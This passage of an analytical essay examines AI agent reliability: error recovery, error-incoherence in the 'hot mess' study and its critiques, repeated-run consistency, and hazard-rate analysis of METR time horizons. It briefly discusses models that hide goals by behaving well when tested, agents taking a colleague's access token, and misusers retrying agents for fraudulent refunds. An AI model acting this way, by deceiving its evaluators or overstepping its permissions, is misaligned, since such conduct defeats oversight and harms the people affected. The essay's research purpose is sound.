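The best evidence of a trend comes from two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Duan and colleagues compared them with Kimi K2.5 on the desktop tasks where all three made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%, and Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The typical recovery took two steps for each model, so the newer Claude model was no faster than the older one.

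The counts for all desktop runs make it possible to distinguish better recovery from fewer mistakes. The averages per run below are calculated from the run and error counts that Duan and colleagues report.

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

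Sonnet 4.5 left about two-thirds fewer unrepaired errors per run than its predecessor, the other Claude model. The number would have fallen to 0.55 if Sonnet 4.5 had only made fewer errors, and to 0.66 if it had only recovered from them more often. Making fewer errors therefore contributed slightly more to the decline than better recovery did. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left fewer unrepaired because it made fewer errors.

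The improvement in recovery is probably real. It is too large to attribute to chance, and the selection effect in Li's study of mathematics problems would work against it. A model that makes half as many errors should be left with the harder ones, yet Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share. But the two models made different errors on these tasks, and Sonnet 4.5's may have been easier to undo. The averages per run are also less certain because Duan and colleagues had to drop 56 of the 360 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 21 by Sonnet 4.5, for incomplete or inconsistent labels.

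A comparison of two models from one company, seven months apart and on one kind of work, cannot establish a rate of progress. ReInBench studied no frontier models from 2026, although the models that labelled its runs are newer than any it studied. *UndoBench* tested a recent Gemini model but no earlier Gemini for comparison. Measuring a trend would require testing several generations of models on the same faults in the same harness. The evidence so far supports an improvement during 2025 on desktop tasks but does not show how far it has continued since.

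## Repeated runs of the same task: are failures becoming less random?

A single failed run doesn't show whether the agent would fail again. The agent may have been unlucky and could succeed on another attempt, or it may have misunderstood the task in a way that would ruin every attempt. Someone who can easily retry a harmful task will eventually overcome bad luck, but retrying won't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time. The protection that unreliability gives therefore depends on the mix of these two kinds of failure, which researchers can measure by giving a model the same task many times.

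### Consistent and random error

Hägele and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in the summer of 2025. They wanted to test the "hot mess" theory of Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, on models' actual errors as well as on people's impressions. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question and split the model's error into two parts:

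$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions $q_1, \ldots, q_N$, error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

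A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, while 1 means it is right on average and all of its error comes from variation. Statisticians usually apply this split to many separately trained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and let its answers vary by chance. For multiple-choice questions about science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), they also varied the worked examples shown before each question.

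The measure is easiest to interpret for agents that write code. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real software problems, and automatic tests check its work. If the agent's code passes a given test in a share $p$ of its runs, then for that test

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}},$$

so the error-incoherence is simply $p$. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that the agent has just failed. Suppose one agent passes every test half the time, while another always passes half of the tests and never passes the rest. Both have a 50% pass rate, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0.5 and the second of 0. After three attempts, the first agent will have passed about 88% of the tests at least once, and the second still only 50%.

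For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues compared probabilities. They asked the commercial models how likely each option was to be correct, and measured the distance between probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

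Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right answer, $f$ is the model's distribution in one attempt, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average over attempts. Other ways of measuring the error gave similar results. When a question has several options, a model that switches between wrong answers also has variance, so high error-incoherence doesn't guarantee that another attempt would succeed.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

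Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each. For SWE-bench, they sorted the tasks by the number of actions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variation. This was their most consistent finding, although the size of the effect differed between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

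Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern on questions about a model's attitudes to its own safety, such as whether it would accept changes to its training. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though they chose this example for its unusually high variance. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing from set options, their replies also generally varied more in content with longer reasoning.

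Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but this doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence, the share of error due to variation. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder. The share can rise only if the additional failures come mostly from tasks that the agent still sometimes completes.

But models reason longer on harder questions, so the comparison mixes the effects of length and difficulty. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had considerably higher error-incoherence. The researchers found the same when they split the runs of each SWE-bench task by number of actions.

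This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes models less consistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can plausibly lead to more. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. Alternatively, early confusion in an attempt may make a model both reason longer and answer more erratically.

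When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, however, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made models erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. An unusually long attempt therefore seems to be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it. A harness might check a run more closely when it takes many more steps than other runs of the same task.

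### Whether correction explains the improvement

Hägele and colleagues think that larger reasoning budgets probably help because they allow more backtracking and error correction. If so, the result would support the idea that better repair makes agents more consistent. They tested this explanation by counting how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" relative to the length of their reasoning, but the results were inconclusive. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU, models were more inconsistent where they wrote "Wait" more often. Since "Wait" often introduces a double-check that changes nothing, the count is a poor measure of actual corrections. The developers of the commercial models also don't publish how their reasoning budgets work.

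Averaging several attempts had a much clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging over $E$ attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, so

$$\text{error-incoherence after averaging} = \frac{\text{variance}/E}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}/E}.$$

If variance and squared bias are both 0.20, averaging four attempts cuts the total error from 0.40 to 0.25 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. More averaging cannot bring the error below 0.20, because the model's consistent mistakes remain.

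An agent can't average its actions in this way. If it emails a customer in one attempt and cancels the order in another, the two actions have no average, and the first attempt's effects are still in place when the second begins. Hägele and colleagues expect random deviations to accumulate over a run unless something actively corrects them. Meyerson and colleagues built a voting system that corrects them by comparing answers before each move. Error recovery corrects mistakes after they happen, and should remove random slips more easily than consistent misunderstandings, which an agent is less likely to notice.

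### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Performance improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest.

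The difference came mainly from variance. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias and so made up a growing share of the remaining error, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

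The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For example, in Google's Gemma3 family it fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that his main conclusion is only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less random. The results support that weaker claim, but not a forecast that larger models will generally fail more randomly.

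### Models trained to pursue a goal step by step

Questions with fixed answers are a poor model of an agent that pursues a goal. Hägele and colleagues therefore trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a bowl in four dimensions,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T} A\,(x-b),$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data contained 20,000 paths that the optimiser took from random starting points. From these, the models learned to predict the next step from the current position.

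Hägele and colleagues then had each model generate its own path from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Bias was the distance between the average final position and the lowest point, and variance was the scatter of the final positions. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Error-incoherence also rose along each path, though in the smaller models it levelled off after they went off course and stalled. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

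This would be reassuring about a model that acquires the wrong goal, because it suggests that the ability to pursue any goal steadily comes later. But the experiment was far from that case. Its largest model had about 5 million parameters, and the training data showed every model the same correct goal throughout. RobertM points out that the smaller models missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The experiment also measured a different kind of variation from the tests of language models. Its models always chose their most likely prediction, so their results varied because of different starting points, not chance between repeated attempts.

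### A larger share of a smaller total

Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes much more reliable. Suppose a developer replaces one model with a better one, with these results:

| Model | Total error | Consistent error (bias²) | Random error (variance) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Newer | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The newer model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its random error has fallen by 65%. Random error makes up a larger share of the total only because consistent error has fallen more, by 85%. Hägele and colleagues say in the revised summary of their work that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur.

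For a safety margin, how often errors occur usually matters more than how random they are. The chance that an agent completes a harmful plan in one run depends on its total error on that plan, not on how much of that error is random. In the example, total error has fallen by three-quarters, so the margin has shrunk a great deal even though error-incoherence has risen.

The mix of random and consistent errors matters when an agent gets several attempts. A rising share of random error is worrying if a criminal can restart the agent until it succeeds. It is more reassuring when the concern is an agent with a lasting unintended goal, since errors that differ from run to run are unlikely to serve one. Even then, the share of consistent error matters less than its amount and what the model consistently does wrong.

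### What the measure leaves out

Much of the dispute about the paper comes from the word "incoherence". The paper measures whether separate attempts at a task go wrong in the same way, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning, an inability to stick to a plan. In a reply published alongside RobertM's critique, a co-author agreed that the term had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The co-author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

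The measure also combines failures with different causes. Suppose that in some runs an agent deletes a folder it was supposed to keep. It may have lost track of the instruction after a lot of other work, or it may never have checked what the folder contained. Or it may have weighed the instruction against finishing the task and decided differently in different runs. Each cause would add to variance, but they need different remedies. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the instruction just before the deletion, or by prompting the agent to look inside the folder first.

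Consistent errors also have mixed causes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a bias, but it probably just lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. RobertM argues that the paper treats such inability as misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a goal that people didn't intend. This objection seems right for most of the tasks. The safety questions come closer to measuring a model's preferences, but they measure how it describes itself, not how it acts as an agent.

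RobertM also describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be almost 1, but it would hardly ever fail, and he doesn't find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary across copies and over time unless training had directly rewarded it. The two are concerned with different dangers, and Sohl-Dickstein's reply addresses a model with a lasting goal of its own. It doesn't help when a user gives the model a harmful task, because a model that almost never fails would leave no safety margin in that case.

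They also disagree about deception. RobertM says that the paper more or less assumes away models that deliberately hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would keep bringing about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would be consistent and would appear as bias. But this is true only if the model pursues its goal during the test. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would make only ordinary mistakes, and researchers could learn nothing about its goal from its error-incoherence.

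RobertM thinks the optimiser experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends in models' error often extend from toy systems to very large ones, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. This is a reasonable defence of studying small models, but the trends that have held up so well concern total error. The trend in error-incoherence changes direction between easy and hard questions, so there isn't yet a single trend to extend. The two sides are closer on the effect of longer tasks, since RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length.

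Hägele and colleagues themselves identify a gap that matters more for today's agents. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

One kind of error is the model's average departure from what its training rewarded. A second kind is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. An agent that takes a colleague's access token to publish an update may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, which would make this entirely an error of the second kind. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks contained little of this second kind. They worry that it would become the main kind of error where the training goal is badly chosen, because more capable models would make fewer errors of every other kind. Their findings therefore give little reassurance about agents that reliably complete tasks in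 unacceptable ways, and they recommend more research on this problem.

### Two years of agent reliability

Seeing how failures change over time requires comparing models released at different times, not just large and small models from the same period. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated airline's customers. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

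They define reliability by borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics. The one closest to the work on error-incoherence is outcome consistency. Each agent tried each of $T$ tasks five times, and if it succeeded in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its outcome consistency is

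$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat p_t(1-\hat p_t).$$

The second form contains $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, the same variance that Hägele and colleagues calculate for a pass-or-fail test. Outcome consistency therefore reflects the amount of random variation, not the share of the error it causes.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models and had improved little, while accuracy had risen substantially. If variation between runs stays about the same while total error falls, variation makes up a larger share of the error. For example, if the variance stays at 0.10 while the error falls from 0.60 to 0.30, its share rises from 17% to 33%. So recent agents' remaining failures are probably more random than those of 2024, mainly because agents no longer fail every time on some tasks where they used to.

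This inference is tentative, partly because the test may have made newer models look less consistent than they are. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where they could. That setting isn't available for reasoning models, so those ran with their developers' defaults. The consistency scores are also rough because they rest on only five attempts per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

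Consistency is also a poor guide to how much protection is left. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has the same consistency, 0.64, as one that succeeds 90% of the time, and an agent that never succeeds is perfectly consistent. As an agent steadily improves from 10% to 90%, its consistency falls to 0 and then recovers. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more in which one they use.

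When the agents did vary between runs, they changed the order of their actions more than the kinds of action they took. An agent might search, read a file and run code in every attempt, but in a different order each time. The same actions could be harmless in one run and damaging in the next if one of them can't be undone, as when an agent sends an email before checking a file instead of after. The cost of a run also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

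### Reliability beyond consistency

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over the 24 months, with a moderate increase on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. They left safety out of the average because a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

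The rise is small partly because some measures have little room to improve. To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time and compared success rates with and without the faults. They also changed the format of the tools and of the data they returned. Most models, old and new, did nearly as well under either kind of disruption as without it. Their robustness scores can therefore hardly rise further, which limits any improvement in the average.

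The agents generally coped with timeouts and error messages from failing tools, so good recovery from visible faults is not new. These results don't show that agents can handle faults with hidden effects, such as the lost confirmations that Sah and colleagues tested.

Agents had more trouble with reworded tasks, sometimes failing when the instructions asked for the same thing in different words. Models varied widely in how much this affected them, and the newest were modestly better. Some of these failures would be consistent for a particular wording, though they may look random to users. A person who wanted an agent to complete a harmful task could try several phrasings and keep the one that worked.

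Predictability has improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. In recent models, stated confidence matched the average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, the agents were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says it is 70% confident is right on average, but its stated confidence doesn't show which runs failed. This limits error recovery, because the agent will accept some failed results as finished work.

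The newest models also broke the rules of the airline simulation less often, according to a language model that judged their runs. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. Agents' consistency has hardly changed, so the drop in violations suggests that developers can reduce some kinds of harm without first making agents succeed every time. This result provides little evidence about deliberate misuse, which the study did not test.

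Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and both benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks compared with the projects developers now give to agents. But their work extends the evidence to models about a year newer than those Hägele and colleagues tested. To compare generations directly, researchers could give successive models from one company the same long tasks, run each task at least 30 times, and report the amounts of consistent and random error as well as their ratio.

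### Reliable enough for whom?

Two common measures of repeated attempts show why an agent can be too unreliable for a business to use and still be dangerous. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, as before, and pass^k is $p^k$.

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 0.6$, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). That makes it far too unreliable for an airline that wants five customers in a row to get the right refund, but very useful to a thief who needs only one fraudulent refund and loses nothing when an attempt fails.

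Rabanser and colleagues found this kind of gap in current agents, which often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. They recommend stricter reliability standards for agents that act without human approval, which makes sense for preventing accidents. There are easier ways to stop the thief. For example, if the airline blocks the account after the first failed attempt, his chance of success falls from 99% to 60%.

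## What survival statistics say about failure during a task

Repeated runs of a task show how consistently an agent fails, but not whether it tends to fail early or late. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last, addresses this with the hazard rate, which is the chance that a run fails at the next moment, given that it has not failed so far. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, an agent that has got through the first few hours will probably get through the next few. Very long plans, including harmful ones, would then be less likely to fail than a calculation that assumes a constant hazard rate suggests.

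A falling hazard might also be a sign of recovery. In the formula for long tasks with recovery, each step has a chance $e(1-r)$ of ending the run. An agent that repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task therefore has a lower but constant hazard. For the hazard to fall, the agent has to make fewer errors as it works or get better at repairing them. Both are plausible, because after three hours an agent may have written tests that expose its mistakes and learned how a project's files fit together. But the hazard would also fall if the hardest decisions came at the start.

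### A half-life for each agent

The debate has mostly used the data behind METR's time horizons, which include several attempts by each agent at each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate for each minute of human time. He judged that this fitted METR's first 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, though he made no formal comparison. If $T_{50}$ is an agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

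$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is closer to a quarter, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

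He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent must get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because an agent that repairs its mistakes at a steady rate would also have a constant hazard.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another explanation he gave was that the human data mixed people of different ability. He warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

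### The Weibull curve

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^k\right], \qquad \text{hazard} = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches the curve, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles every time horizon. The shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes with length. When $k=1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's half-life model. The hazard rises with length if $k$ is above 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for humans. At $k=0.6$, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the length doubles, and at $k=0.37$ it drops by about 35%.

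The formula gives these success rates for three agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Shape $k$ | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 22% |

A lower shape parameter therefore means a lower success rate on short tasks and a higher one on long tasks. If the parameter is 0.6, an agent completes tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon about 23 times as often as the half-life model predicts. The safety margin would then be thinner than that model implies.

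In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that progress had come almost entirely from the scale parameter, while the shape had hardly changed as models improved. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a scale close to the human one but a shape like that of other agents.

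METR's own analysis uses a log-logistic curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^\beta},$$

which also implies a falling hazard when $\beta$ is 1 or less. It fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the two predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. It also reports that the log-logistic curve predicted best when all models shared one slope, which agrees with Ord's observation about the shape.

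The two curves differ greatly at high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull puts an agent's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, so the Weibull might give one minute where the log-logistic gives 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons well. Choosing a curve is also difficult outside METR's tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-hazard curve with a logistic one on a set of mathematical problems, and the two curves gave similar rankings of models and broadly comparable horizons.

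The shape of the fitted curve is also sensitive to a few results. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, because they mix some long tasks with short ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A flatter curve looks like a faster-falling hazard, so part of the decline that Hamilton found may come from failures on very easy tasks and from imprecise timing.

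### A falling curve without a falling hazard

A more basic objection is that all of these hazard rates come from comparing short tasks with long ones, because METR records whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a comparison cannot separate a hazard that falls during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks.

Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

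| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 44% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 5% |

The agent never becomes more reliable, but someone who saw only the combined results would conclude that it improved greatly after the first few hours. The agent fails nearly all of the long hard tasks, so its successes at eight hours are almost all on easy ones, and the combined hazard approaches the easy tasks' 5%.

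Zhao proves a general version of this. If difficulty varies across tasks in the right way, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 can arise from tasks whose own shape is any value from 0.6 up, even above 1. Hamilton's result therefore rules out only a hazard that falls even faster within each task. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the fitted shape was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates for leading models, which Zhao gives as 0.6 to 0.9, are less extreme than 0.53.

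This could also explain why the shape is stable. If it depends mostly on how widely METR's tasks vary in difficulty, different models tested on the same tasks should have similar shapes, however well they recover from errors. The low value for humans could reflect differences between people as well as between tasks.

METR's tasks do seem to vary a good deal in difficulty. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Many tasks were far easier or harder for AI than others that take people equally long. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss may have overestimated the spread, because some task lengths are rough guesses rather than timings. By his count, people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

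Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder than 3-minute tasks, which is another reason not to read the curve as a record of what happens during a run. If it were a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost never fail between the third minute and the thirtieth. A more natural explanation is that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty in that range.

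### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations under certain assumptions. In the two-group example, an agent attempts each four-hour task twice. It succeeds both times on 66% of the easy tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones, or 33% overall. If all four-hour tasks were equally difficult, it would succeed both times on only 19%, the square of its 44% success rate.

The 33% is also exactly the success rate for a single run at eight hours. With a constant hazard, getting through the same four hours twice is as risky as going on for another four. If the hazard fell during a task, repeating the dangerous early part would be riskier than continuing. If it rose, continuing would be riskier. For tasks with a Weibull hazard of shape $k$, whatever their mix of difficulties, Zhao derives

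$$\Pr(\text{two runs both succeed at length } t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right).$$

The quantity to estimate is $1/k$, which is above 1 if the hazard falls, 1 if it is constant, and below 1 if it rises.

Zhao estimated it from METR's older release of 170 tasks and its newer release of 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. In the main analyses, no model in either release had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Repeated runs thus provide no evidence of a falling hazard, though Zhao points out that this does not prove that none exists.

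For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates even suggest that the hazard rises. All five such models in the older data had intervals below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), so two successes on one task were about as likely as one success on a task 23% longer. In the newer data, nine of ten strong models had intervals below 1. But when Zhao compared runs started at different times, which was possible for five of the ten, only three had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten did, and the median estimate for all models in the newer data moved closer to 1, from 0.66 to 0.78.

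Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, found a similar pattern in the same data by estimating the task length at which an agent had an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. The usual 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as that. If every task had a constant hazard, it would be four times as long.

Zhao's conclusions assume that separate runs of a task are independent. If a server fault spoils five runs started together, their agreement will look like evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, but this does not remove causes that persist across batches. In simulations, his test for such correlation detected a moderate amount at most 13% of the time. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the results did not influence which tasks METR ran more often,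 and that the overall success curve is log-logistic.

The most important assumption is that a task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. We can't check this with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, an estimate of $1/k$ below 1 may mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs. An agent that always solved some tasks and never solved the others would have a $1/k$ of 0, the most extreme "rising hazard" possible, even if nothing about the agent changed during a run. A value as low as GPT-5's could therefore reflect a sharp limit on what the model can do.

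Zhao's paper is also very new and has only one author. No one has independently replicated it, and AI assistants did much of its mathematical derivation. But its central formula is short and easy to check, and the objection to inferring a falling hazard from METR's curve does not depend on the estimates.

### When every run has the same result

Fithian and Nguyen give a simpler indication of how much agents' results depend on the task. They grouped runs by AI and task, and in 83% of the groups, either every run passed or every run failed. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of the groups. Even 60% is high because METR's tasks range from seconds to more than 20 hours in length, and many are much too easy or much too hard for any given AI.

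METR typically runs each task eight times. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, all eight runs will agree (all succeed or all fail) less than 1% of the time. At 80%, they will agree about 17% of the time, and at 95%, about 66%. So much agreement implies that agents succeed almost always or almost never on many tasks, unless something else, such as a shared fault, makes the runs agree.

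If so, most failures come from tasks the agent can't do. Suppose an agent always solves 45 of 100 tasks, never solves another 45, and solves the remaining 10 half the time. Its success rate is 50%, but 90% of its failures are on tasks it never solves. Random derailment, such as losing track of the goal in one run but not the next, could explain only the other 10%. But an agent may also derail in the same way on every attempt, for example by always looping at the same obstacle, so repeated failure on a task doesn't show whether the agent derailed or lacked the skill or knowledge.

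In either case, retrying helps less than it would if failures were random. In the two-group example, an agent that completes 44% of four-hour tasks would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts if every task were equally difficult, but it has only a 54% chance with the mixture of easy and hard tasks. This limit on the benefit of retrying lasts only until a new model acquires the missing ability.

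However, an agent that fails a task eight times may still be able to do it. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, but has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. Eight runs per task are enough to show that chance is not the main reason agents fail, but they don't show that a determined person who kept retrying would fail too.

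### Following one task at several lengths

METR's data thus give no good reason to believe that agents recover better late in a task. They don't rule it out either, because the evidence for a rising hazard depends on untested assumptions. Answering the question requires experiments that vary the length of a single task or score each step.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of three tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one, adding long whole numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools. In all 19 combinations of model and task for which they had results, accuracy fell faster than it would with a constant error rate. It stayed high at first, then collapsed at somewhere between 7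 and 344 operations.

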